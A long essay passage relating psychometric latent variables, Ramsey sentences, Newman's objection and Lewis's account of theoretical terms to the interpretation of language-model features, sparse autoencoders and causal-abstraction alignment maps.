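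Borsboom and colleagues nevertheless argue that anyone who uses the standard model assumes that the latent variable exists independently of the test. If it were only the weighted sum, a test with questions *a* and *b* would measure one variable, and a test with questions *b* and *c* would measure another. Psychologists could not say that all three questions measure the same thing. They also couldn't make sense of adaptive tests, which give people different questions and place them on a single scale.

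The argument from error is stronger. If John has a higher weighted sum than Jane, the theory still allows that Jane may be more intelligent, and can even give the probability of such a mistake. But a mistake is possible only if John and Jane have true positions on the scale.

It also matters whether a model treats the latent variable as a cause or a result of what is measured. In a model of dominance, the latent variable is the cause: being dominant makes people more likely to agree that they would make a good military leader. Borsboom and colleagues call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the latent variable summarises the measurements. Socioeconomic status, for example, summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status and not the other way round. A researcher can use status to predict health without supposing that it exists apart from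 those measurements.

These arguments show what a psychologist assumes by using a reflective model, not that the assumption is true. A psychologist can also avoid the assumption by treating the weighted sum as a convenient summary of the data. Borsboom and colleagues reply that this leaves no principled reason to prefer the model's weights to any others. Thomson's model also limits what the argument from error proves. John and Jane could be ranked in the wrong order on the total of their small abilities, so a ranking could be mistaken even without a common cause.

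They also distinguished differences between people from processes within a person. Suppose a model gives people at John's level a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. John himself might get it right seven times in ten, or 70 per cent of the people at his level might always get it right and the rest always get it wrong. The standard model fits both cases. They concluded that a latent variable might cause differences between people without having any causal role within an individual. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within each person. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2017), where he credited the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of these models.

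### "Reasoning" as a score and as a process

People who study language models face the same problem when they name an ability after a test. Roitblat takes an example from a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang, who define reasoning as a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions. Reasoning in this sense is a hypothetical construct. Huang and Chang then report that language models perform strongly on some reasoning tasks, although it is unclear whether the models are "actually reasoning". Roitblat thinks "reasoning" has now become an intervening variable, a label for performance on tests.

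This is a little unfair to the survey, since the sentence he objects to does separate performance on the tasks from the process. But he is right that if "reasoning" means a high score on reasoning tests, it can't explain the high score, just as resistance can't explain the voltage drop. He compares two people who pass the bar exam with the same score, one who studied law and one who memorised the answers without learning any law.

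Roitblat also argued that language models contain only statistical relations among words, because their designers built them that way and trained them to guess the next word. That doesn't follow, because the training task determines what a network is rewarded for but leaves open how the network earns the reward. Shai and colleagues' transformers were trained only to predict the next token, yet they kept track of distinctions that made no difference to it. One can still call this statistics, but it is more than a record of which words follow which.

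Several of his claims about what models can do are now out of date. In 2024 he reported asking ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it answered that they weigh the same. He attributed the error to the rare wording, since a web search found 4,750 results for a question about a pound of each and only one for his version. Today's leading models get this right. He also suggested that models appeared to learn three-digit addition because they had memorised more examples. This was possible, since there are only 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. But models can now add much longer numbers, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise.

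He also called invention essential to intelligence, and contrasted it with repeating what people have already written. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. His statement that there was no evidence of deeper processes in language models no longer holds, if "deeper" means more than matching familiar wording.

Explaining a model's success by saying that it reasoned can still be circular. If a model finds a proof that nobody had written, it can't have remembered the proof, but its success doesn't identify the process it used. An explanation based on reasoning has to describe that process, for example by claiming that the model works out an intermediate conclusion and uses it to reach the next. That claim could be false even if the proof is correct.

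### Two claims about an SAE latent

An SAE's encoder equation defines each latent's value as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so no discovery about the network could make that value wrong. For example, if the activations are (2, −1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and the constant is −1.5, the latent's value is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

Considered only as a number, the latent is therefore a dispensable intervening variable. It is like a psychologist's weighted sum, except that the formula sets negative results to zero. Roitblat generally treats latent variables in computing this way. He points out that nobody thinks there is a hill inside a program that uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error.

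The second equation of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the form of a reflective model because it expresses the activations in terms of the latents, as Spearman's equation expresses test scores in terms of *g*. A researcher who reads it as a description of how the network produced the activations is making a hypothesis about the network. The network doesn't run the SAE, and training the SAE shows only that a few latents at a time are enough to approximate the activations.

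So when a researcher says that the network computes with "the Arabic feature" as a unit, the claim goes beyond the formula in several ways, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| What the claim adds | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Later layers use the latent's direction | Changing the activations along that direction makes no difference to anything the network does afterwards |
| They use it as a single quantity | The latent combines several variables, such as one for Arabic news and one for Arabic scripture, and later layers use them separately |
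| The unit works in the same way on new texts | On some new texts the latent is high, but the network behaves as if the unit were absent |
| The unit exists independently of this SAE | Other methods of measuring it give unrelated values |

None of these findings would change the latent's value on any text. If the latent turned out to combine several variables, "the Arabic feature" would be like *g* in Thomson's model. The phrase would refer to a real total, but the researcher would be wrong to treat that total as one of the network's own variables.

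The argument from error applies here as well. A researcher may say that the SAE gave the wrong value for the network's Arabic unit on some passage. This makes sense only if the unit has a value of its own, which the SAE estimates. Someone who thinks the feature is just the formula has to say the SAE is always right.

A latent might summarise how thousands of texts differ without being a step in the model's processing of any one of them, just as the general intelligence factor *g* might describe differences between people without operating in any individual. Researchers who study models have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can follow a single text through the network and check whether the latent is a step in processing it.

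Checking matters because the texts on which a latent is most active can mislead. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) describes SAE latents from Pythia, a family of small language models. When he studied how the models handled relative clauses, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts on which they were most active suggested a narrower meaning. He argues that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it and may vary with context. Even a correct label may explain little. A unit that detects Arabic letters and a unit that responds to Arabic grammar could both count as an Arabic feature, but the second would be much harder to explain.

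### Whether every feature has a direction

Even if one latent stands for a unit the network uses, the network may not consist entirely of such units. Smith, who worked on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions in activation space, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak version and that the strong one is probably false.

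People who hold the strong version often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own. His counterexample is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a number to track its progress. The program depends on this number, but it isn't a property of the input or the output. If a network kept such a counter, a researcher who read the texts on which it was active might find nothing in common among them. This is a good reason not to expect a readable label for every latent, but it isn't evidence against the strong version, because the network could still store the counter along a direction.

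In another of his examples, a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, and represents a red circle by adding the direction for red to the direction for circle. An SAE with enough latents might learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, instead of the real six.

The usual training penalty even favors this. Suppose the six directions are at right angles and every latent's direction has length 1. With six latents, the SAE reconstructs a red circle by setting "red" and "circle" to 1 each, for a total of 2. With nine, it sets a single "red circle" latent to √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty grows with the total, so training favors the nine. Each of these latents has an exact value on every input, and "red circle" is an accurate label, yet the network has no red-circle unit. If a blue triangle had never appeared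 in the SAE's training data, the SAE would have no latent for it, but the network could still represent it by adding blue to triangle.

Making the SAE larger can therefore make it worse. In the extreme case, as Smith notes, an SAE could have a separate latent for every item in the data. The example of colours and shapes shows that an SAE can miss the real directions even when they exist. But it doesn't count against the strong version either, since every colour and every shape in it has a direction.

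Smith's argument about tacit knowledge does bear on the strong version. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that a system can know how to do something without storing that knowledge as a separate item. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of habits that together always produce legal knight moves. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, may choose one move over another because the search gave better results on average. It represents its decision, but it may not represent the reasons anywhere. Smith uses this example to show that a system can act on something it doesn't explicitly represent, though he doesn't expect to find this kind of search written into a language model's weights.

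Several arguments have been made for the strong version. A layer of a network takes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read a property stored along a direction in one step. A property stored in a more complicated way would take more computation to read. A commenter on the essay argued that directions are especially likely where a network must both combine features and make decisions based on them. Researchers have also found many directions that seem to affect what a model does, including one for refusing requests. Finally, language models can recall many facts for which nobody has found a feature, and some researchers take this as a sign that larger SAEs will find more. This last argument is circular, because it assumes that the model must store each fact as a direction.

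In a reply to readers, Smith argued that if a network has a definite set of true features, sufficiently large and well-tuned SAEs should converge on them. He knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. This is a fair test of the strong version in principle, but a failure to converge could mean either that the true features don't exist or that the training penalty favours the wrong directions, as it does with the coloured shapes. Another reader pointed out that we also can't tell with existing methods whether the strong version is false or is true of features that people can't understand.

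How much this matters depends on what researchers want to do. To find a dangerous feature in a model, they need only the weak version, because one example is enough. Some have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking that each is safe. But if a model can pursue a goal without representing it anywhere, as a bacterium spreads its genes without representing that aim, the model could be dangerous even if every feature on the list is harmless.

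## Ramsey sentences and the problem that they are too easily true

A researcher who says a network computes with an Arabic feature is claiming that there is something in the network that plays a certain role. In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed putting a whole theory into that form, with "there is something that" in place of each theoretical term. But in standard logic a Ramsey sentence is true too easily, and machine-learning researchers have recently found a similar problem with claims about which algorithm a network runs.

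### Building the sentence

The miniature theory of white phosphorus has two theoretical terms and seven sentences. A logician can turn it into a Ramsey sentence in three steps:

1. Join the seven sentences with "and" to make one long sentence.
2. Replace "white phosphorus" with a variable, φ, wherever it occurs, and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C" with another, ψ.
3. Write "there are properties φ and ψ such that" at the front.

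In symbols, the result is

∃φ ∃ψ ∀x [(φx ⊃ (Gx ∧ Tx ∧ Vx ∧ Ex ∧ Sx)) ∧ (ψx ⊃ Fx) ∧ (φx ⊃ ψx)]

where G, T, V, E and S are the five symptoms and F is bursting into flame in warm air. In words, there are two properties such that anything with the first has all five symptoms, anything with the second bursts into flame in warm air, and anything with the first also has the second.

The logician has to join the sentences before replacing the terms. Replacing the terms one sentence at a time would establish only that some property goes with a garlic smell and that some property, possibly a different one, goes with skin burns. The method therefore needs a theory with finitely many postulates, since nobody can join an infinite list into one sentence.

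A theory's Ramsey sentence keeps all of the theory's observational consequences. Suppose a theory implies that a needle will move. If its Ramsey sentence is true, then some properties fit the theory's description. If we let the theoretical terms stand for those properties, the theory is true, so the needle will move. This conclusion contains no theoretical terms, so it holds however we interpret them. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland proves the stronger result that the theory and its Ramsey sentence also imply the same claims about unobservable things, such as how many there are, as long as those claims don't use the theory's own predicates.

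A Ramsey sentence makes the same deductive connections as a Craig replacement, but in one sentence instead of an infinite list. It requires a more powerful logic, in which "there is" can apply to properties as well as objects. Hempel thought the method avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter", by "replacing Latin constants by Greek variables". A physicist who stops saying "electron" and says "there is a kind of thing that" still asserts that such things exist, with no guarantee that anyone can observe them.

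Hempel liked Ramsey sentences better as a way to understand a theory's logical character, and he called them perhaps the most satisfactory way to do so. A sentence with an undefined term is like "x is taller than Bill", which is neither true nor false until somebody specifies x. Adding "there is an x such that" makes the sentence true or false.

Structural realists hold that science can tell us how unobservable things are related but not what they are like in themselves. John Worrall and Elie Zahar later proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence captures this structural knowledge. Someone could then believe more than the theory's predictions without believing the whole theory.

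### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had already found this problem in 1928, when he reviewed a book in which Bertrand Russell defended a similar view of physics. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure one likes, provided it has enough members.

Suppose a theory posits three hidden things, one of which bears a certain relation to each of the other two, as a mother does to two daughters. Any three things can be related this way. For a spoon, a cloud and a teapot, the pairs (spoon, cloud) and (spoon, teapot) are enough, because in standard logic a relation is just a set of pairs, however arbitrary. So someone who asserts that such a relation exists asserts only that there are at least three things.

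The general proof works the same way. Let R be a relation on a collection D, and let X be any collection with at least as many members. Match each member *a* of D with a different member m(a) of X. Then

R′ = {(m(a), m(b)) : (a, b) is in R}

is a relation on the matched members of X, and it has the same structure as R. Ketland gives the example of a theory on which moments of time, ordered by "before", form a continuum like the real numbers. Its Ramsey sentence is that some collection of things and some relation between them have this structure. That is true if there are at least as many things as real numbers, even if time itself passes in discrete steps.

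A theory that makes predictions also has to get the observations right. In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that if such a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must be true, provided the right number of things exist. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* credits them with being the first to turn Newman's point against Ramsey sentences. Ketland showed in 2004 that their claim is very nearly correct. The Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model, an arrangement of things in which it is true, whose observable part matches the real one and whose unobservable part has the right number of members. This condition is slightly stronger than having true observational consequences, because two arrangements of observable things can differ in ways that the observational language can't express.

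For example, suppose a theory posits that every visible grain of sand has exactly two invisible particles attached to it, and that no particle is attached to more than one grain. Its Ramsey sentence is true if there are at least twice as many unobservable things as grains, even if none of them are near the sand.

*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that a structural realist of this kind believes more or less what a constructive empiricist believes. Constructive empiricism is van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. The structural realist also has a view on how many unobservable things there are.

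The phosphorus theory is an even simpler case, because it is about objects a chemist can handle and only the properties are hidden. Let φ and ψ both be a property that nothing has, such as being a round square. Then everything with φ has the five symptoms, because nothing has φ, and the other two conditions hold for the same reason. The Ramsey sentence is therefore a logical truth, which fits with the original theory having no observational consequences.

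One could try to fix this by adding that something has φ. The new sentence is true if and only if some object has all five symptoms and bursts into flame in warm air. If there is such an object *b*, let φ and ψ both be the property of being *b*. Only *b* has that property, so everything with it has the symptoms and burns. If there is no such object, no choice of φ will work. The sentence could therefore be true in a universe without phosphorus, if somebody mixed other chemicals into a lump with these observable traits.

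This is a serious problem for Hempel's account of existence. If the claim that a theory's entities exist is just its Ramsey sentence, the mixed lump would be enough to make it true. Hempel complains that Ramsey's method removes the names of hypothetical entities but keeps the entities, and this complaint holds only if "there is a property" means more than "there is a set of objects".

Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, argues that a Ramsey sentence is far from a near-tautology and has as much physical content as the theory itself. He is right that it is not generally a tautology, since a single failed prediction can refute it. But Newman could accept this, because he argues only that the sentence has little content beyond its testable predictions. Raatikainen, in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, separately objects that replacing a theory's terms may destroy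 its inductive connections. For example, the Ramsey sentence of the phosphorus theory is a logical truth, so a chemist can't use it to predict a fire.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task often propose an algorithm and look for its variables among the activations. Suppose that the task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

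B₁ = "yes" if the first two objects match, and "no" otherwise

B₂ = "yes" if the last two objects match, and "no" otherwise

The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. A probe might find B₁ in the activations, but that wouldn't show that the network uses it, so researchers test this with an interchange intervention. If the input is circle, circle, star, moon, then B₁ is "yes", B₂ is "no" and the answer is "no". If the input is star, moon, circle, circle, then B₁ is "no". Copying that value into the first run makes B₁ and B₂ agree, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". A network that runs this algorithm should also change its answer when researchers copy over the activations that correspond to B₁.

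Because B₁ may not correspond to any single neuron, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers and assigns some of these to B₁ and others to B₂. To intervene on B₁, they apply the map, replace the numbers for B₁ with those from the other input, apply the inverse map and run the rest of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy.

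An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. "Some map" has the same role here as "some property" in a Ramsey sentence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any map will do. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

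- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if it never ends, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

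The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they have on real inputs or after other such interventions. Sutter and colleagues also proved that even transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition if their activations have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

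The proof relies on the map's expressive power. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute B₁, and store its value in one of the new numbers. The spare units preserve everything else. When a researcher changes B₁ and translates back, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

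To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained some on a small network that solved the task with two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm above fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that its variables were harder to find there. When the maps were small neural networks, accuracy no longer fell. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

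The result with Pythia language models was more striking. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to somebody. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. Non-linear alignment maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size when the weights were random. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so they didn't even satisfy the theorem's last condition, and the alignment map must have supplied the ability they lacked.

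Training the language model did affect how complex the map had to be. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

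### Readable latents in random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise a related problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each latent from texts that activated it, and used the description to pick out other words that activated the latent. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, particularly among the larger models. They worked no better than chance in a control where a word got a new random vector each time it occurred.

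A small calculation shows how random weights might leave something readable. Suppose that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of *z* are zero. If the next layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same and still has only a few active entries. If *z* records which words are present, an SAE can find latents for words in a network that has learned nothing. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and might even increase it.

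The latents still differed in another way, since those in the later layers of trained models tended to be active on a wider variety of words, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score for the descriptions doesn't show that SAEs find something more in trained models, not that they find nothing more. A latent in a random network that is active only on "Tuesday" does track something real, and a researcher who calls it "the Tuesday latent" has labelled it correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned about Tuesdays.

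Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE rather than the network. They trained SAEs in which either the latents' directions or the weights that determine when latents are active stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones for readable descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). They did just as well when researchers used latents to edit the model's output (0.73 against 0.72), so the problem also affects tests that intervene on the network.

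One of their versions was not very random, because it let each direction move until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its random starting direction and still have a component of 0.6 along a real feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, the fourth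 type recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered only three directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well whether it finds nearly all of the true directions or almost none.

### What interventions change

Newman's result and the theorem about networks both concern claims that something exists which fits a description. In each case, the claim becomes almost empty when nothing limits what may do the fitting:

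| | Ramsey sentence | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | Properties and relations | An alignment map |
| What has to match | The observations | The outputs, with and without interventions |
| How much room it needs | Enough unobservable things | Enough units, and different activations for different inputs |

The middle row shows an important difference. Newman's relations only have to fit the facts as they are. Nobody can change which things are paired on the list of spoon, cloud and teapot and watch what happens. An alignment map has to give the right outputs when a researcher changes the network, and the researcher can't alter the later layers.

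This does not block Newman's trick. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem, arguing that on a simple account of computation almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that an object's parts must also affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem about networks as an even stronger argument of the same kind as Putnam's and Searle's, because it holds even with such causal requirements.

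It survives them because the map determines what counts as an intervention on B₁. If the map is complicated, changing the one number assigned to B₁ may change every activation in the layer. Even when the output then changes as predicted, it doesn't follow that the network had a component for B₁ before the map was made.

The theorem is also weaker than Newman's result in that an alignment map may exist without anyone being able to find it, whereas Newman's relation is easy to write down, at least for a finite collection. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first object into its intermediate variable. No map they trained did much better than 50 per cent, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. They found near-perfect maps for two other algorithms in the same experiments, though Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding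 maps as if it were typical.

### Which properties should count

The obvious remedy for both problems is to restrict what can count as a fit. For Ramsey sentences, the best-known proposal draws on David Lewis, who argued in 1983 that only some properties are natural. Things that share a natural property, such as a certain mass or charge, really resemble one another, whereas the members of an arbitrary set may have nothing in common except their membership. If φ must be natural, being *b* no longer counts, and the sentence about phosphorus can be false even if somebody has mixed a lump with all the right traits.

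Lewis thought that how natural a property is doesn't depend on our interests. If he was right, the restriction to natural properties makes the Ramsey sentence a stronger claim about the world. Some evidence suggests that properties do differ in naturalness. The miniature theory doesn't mention that white phosphorus melts at about 44 °C, but a chemist who has measured one pure sample can expect the next to melt at the same temperature. Knowing only that two lumps are on the same arbitrary list gives no reason to expect this. But being white phosphorus is not a fundamental property like charge, so the restriction has to allow for degrees of naturalness, and it is harder to believe that there is an objective fact about exactly where the cut-off should be.

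Structural realists have a further worry, because they wanted to claim knowledge only of structure, and knowing that a relation is natural goes beyond that. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, therefore looked for other solutions. They argued first that structural realists need not replace as many terms as Ketland's formal proof does. The proof replaces even mixed relations, which hold between observable and unobservable things. If "attached to" keeps its ordinary meaning instead, the theory about sand requires particles that really are attached to the grains.

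But Melia and Saatsi found that closely related arguments still apply. Suppose the theory adds that one of the two particles on each grain has a new property, "charm", and the other lacks it. The logician replaces "charm" with a variable. As long as each grain has its two particles, anyone can pick one from each pair and let the variable stand for the chosen set. The mixed relation still prevents the claim that the particles exist from being too easily true, but if they do exist, the claim about charm is automatically true.

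Melia and Saatsi preferred to solve this by adding expressions such as "it is physically necessary that". The theory of phosphorus would then require a property that, by the laws of nature, always goes with the five symptoms and with burning. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, replied that this solution effectively needs the restriction to natural properties that they had rejected. The phosphorus example suggests why. Let φ and ψ both be the property of having all six observable traits. It is necessary that anything with all six has each of them, so the stronger sentence is still true whenever some object has all six.

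Requiring φ to *cause* the traits would exclude this choice, because having a garlic smell and five other traits doesn't cause the garlic smell. Of these restrictions, this one is closest to what a chemist means by saying that the smell is due to phosphorus. But it works only if "cause" keeps its ordinary meaning, and the theorem about networks shows that even causal claims can be made true too easily when we can define the variables however we like.

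### Linear maps, simple maps and new cases

For networks, researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to these, and there is a reason to prefer them beyond convenience, since the next layer can easily use a variable stored along a direction.

As a general rule, though, it assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. No linear map separates the positions properly, but the network still stores and uses them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a large pretrained language model where a variable of this kind was stored non-linearly, but most researchers have searched with linear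 methods, which would tend to miss one.

Requiring the maps to be linear does not rule out every spurious success either. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

A more flexible approach is to allow any map but penalize complexity. The best evidence that this tracks something real is that simpler maps were enough as training went on. The algorithm, the task and the test stayed the same, so the change must have been in the network. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the success of linear maps in the trained model as a sign of linear storage, but said they couldn't formalize this intuition. They call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Every algorithm fits if maps are unrestricted, but a researcher who allows only linear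 maps may miss what the network does, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in between.

Comparing the trained network with a random one can partly settle how much complexity to allow in the map. If a map of a certain size scores 100 per cent on random weights, then the same score on trained weights is no evidence that the network has learned the algorithm. If it scores 50 per cent on random weights and 95 per cent on trained weights, the difference needs explaining. The amount of complexity to allow may vary with the type of map and the amount of data used to fit it.

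Another test is whether a map works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the task about names worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the maps were trained on one set of names and tested on another. A model that can do the task has some way of handling names it hasn't encountered in that setting. A map that fails on those names doesn't capture that method, and has probably learned facts about particular names instead. The property of being *b* fails in the same way, since a chemist can't use it to predict anything about the next sample.

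### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept much of what seems troubling about the theorem. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted class of maps, and they are inclined to permit all maps. They reason that even a very strange map would in principle let a researcher control the network completely in the algorithm's terms. They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it, and apply the restrictions to explanation.

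They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One component computes B₁, whether the first two objects match. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither computes B₂, whether the last two match, but we can recover B₂ by checking whether the two components agree. So the circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ under a suitable translation. To set B₁ to "no" without changing B₂, an engineer would have to fix the first component at "no" and rewire the second to output "yes" exactly when the last two objects differ.

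Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. We almost always want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second, and can also tell up from down. If the child judges separately whether each pair matches, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that whatever corresponded to B₂ stood for sameness only among faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would perform on altered versions of a task.

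This makes the choice of map depend on what we want to explain, but only in that our interests determine which new cases we ask about. Whether a map fitted to one set of names works on another depends on the network and the map, not on which answer researchers prefer. Generalisation therefore has a better claim to track truth than linearity or simplicity, which are useful mainly because they help researchers find maps that generalise.

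Their account makes implementation so easy to achieve that it can't settle what is in the network. The same circuit implements both the algorithm with B₂ and a different algorithm without it. If "B₂" referred to something in a network whenever the network implemented an algorithm containing that variable, the term would almost never fail to refer.

A network would also almost never count as making a mistake. Suppose that a network behaves as if it ran the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. It seems natural to say that it misrepresents those faces. But as Geiger and colleagues note, we could replace B₂ with a variable that differs only for that pair, and the network would then fit the new algorithm perfectly. To call its behavior a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler variable even though it fits slightly worse. That preference is justified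 if the simpler variable predicts what the network does with other faces, or what it will do after further training.

Requiring the map to generalise still leaves some choices open. Suppose a researcher relabels both variables, so that B₁ and B₂ record whether the objects in each pair *differ*. The two variables agree in exactly the same cases as before, so every output is the same, including after interventions and on new objects. The new map is as simple as the old one, and nothing inside the algorithm determines whether its variables stand for sameness or difference.

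## Which thing a term refers to when several fit

The same algorithm fits the same network whether B₁ records that two objects match or that they differ. Scientific theories can have this problem too. If several things could play the role a theory describes, which one does the theory's term name? The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known answer in 1970, and it also suggests what to say when nothing fits the role exactly.

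### Naming whatever plays the role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argued that scientists can define a new theory's terms using terms they already understand. Each new term names whatever plays the role the theory gives it. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, reproduce an illustration Lewis published in 1972. A detective tells the people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners had never heard these names before, but they understand them by the end, because X is whoever did what the story says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story in that order, and no other three people do, then X is Plum.

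To apply this to a scientific theory, write it as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. The Ramsey sentence states that at least one list of things fits:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]

The Carnap sentence states that if any list fits, then the things named by the new terms do:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ] ⊃ T[t₁, …, tₙ]

The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are together equivalent to the theory. The Carnap sentence has no consequences in the old vocabulary except truths of logic. Carnap therefore treated the Ramsey sentence as the theory's factual content and the Carnap sentence as a stipulation about what the theory's terms mean.

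Lewis thought this stipulation was too weak. On his definition, t₁ names the first thing on the only list that fits the theory, t₂ names the second, and so on. The definitions use only the old vocabulary, so they aren't circular, even though the theory describes the new things partly by their relations to one another.

Anyone who accepts these definitions can replace every theoretical term with a description, so the terms are dispensable. Lewis would call this an elimination of theoretical terms "if you insist", but he preferred to call it a vindication. The guests could replace "X" with "the conspirator who was Body's partner in Uganda" and still be talking about Plum. A physicist could likewise replace "electron" with its definition, which also specifies what "electron" refers to.

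### No fit, a near fit and several fits

Nothing fits the phlogiston theory, but its Carnap sentence is still true because it only states what follows if something does fit. The sentence therefore leaves open what "phlogiston" names. Lewis thought this was too weak. Chemists introduced the word to name something that plays a certain role in burning, and since nothing comes close to playing that role, the word names nothing.

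Suppose instead that the detective makes one small mistake, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Nobody fits the story exactly, but the guests would still say that Y is Peacock. Lewis allowed terms to name the things that come nearest to fitting a theory, if they come near enough. He suggested treating a slightly weaker theory as the one that introduces the terms, and the rest of the original theory as further claims about the things they name.

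A term can refer to something that fits most of a theory, so one false law need not leave all of the theory's terms without reference, as it would on Hempel's account. Likewise, "the Arabic feature" can refer to a unit that responds to both Arabic and Hebrew if the unit does most of what the researcher says it does and nothing else comes as close.

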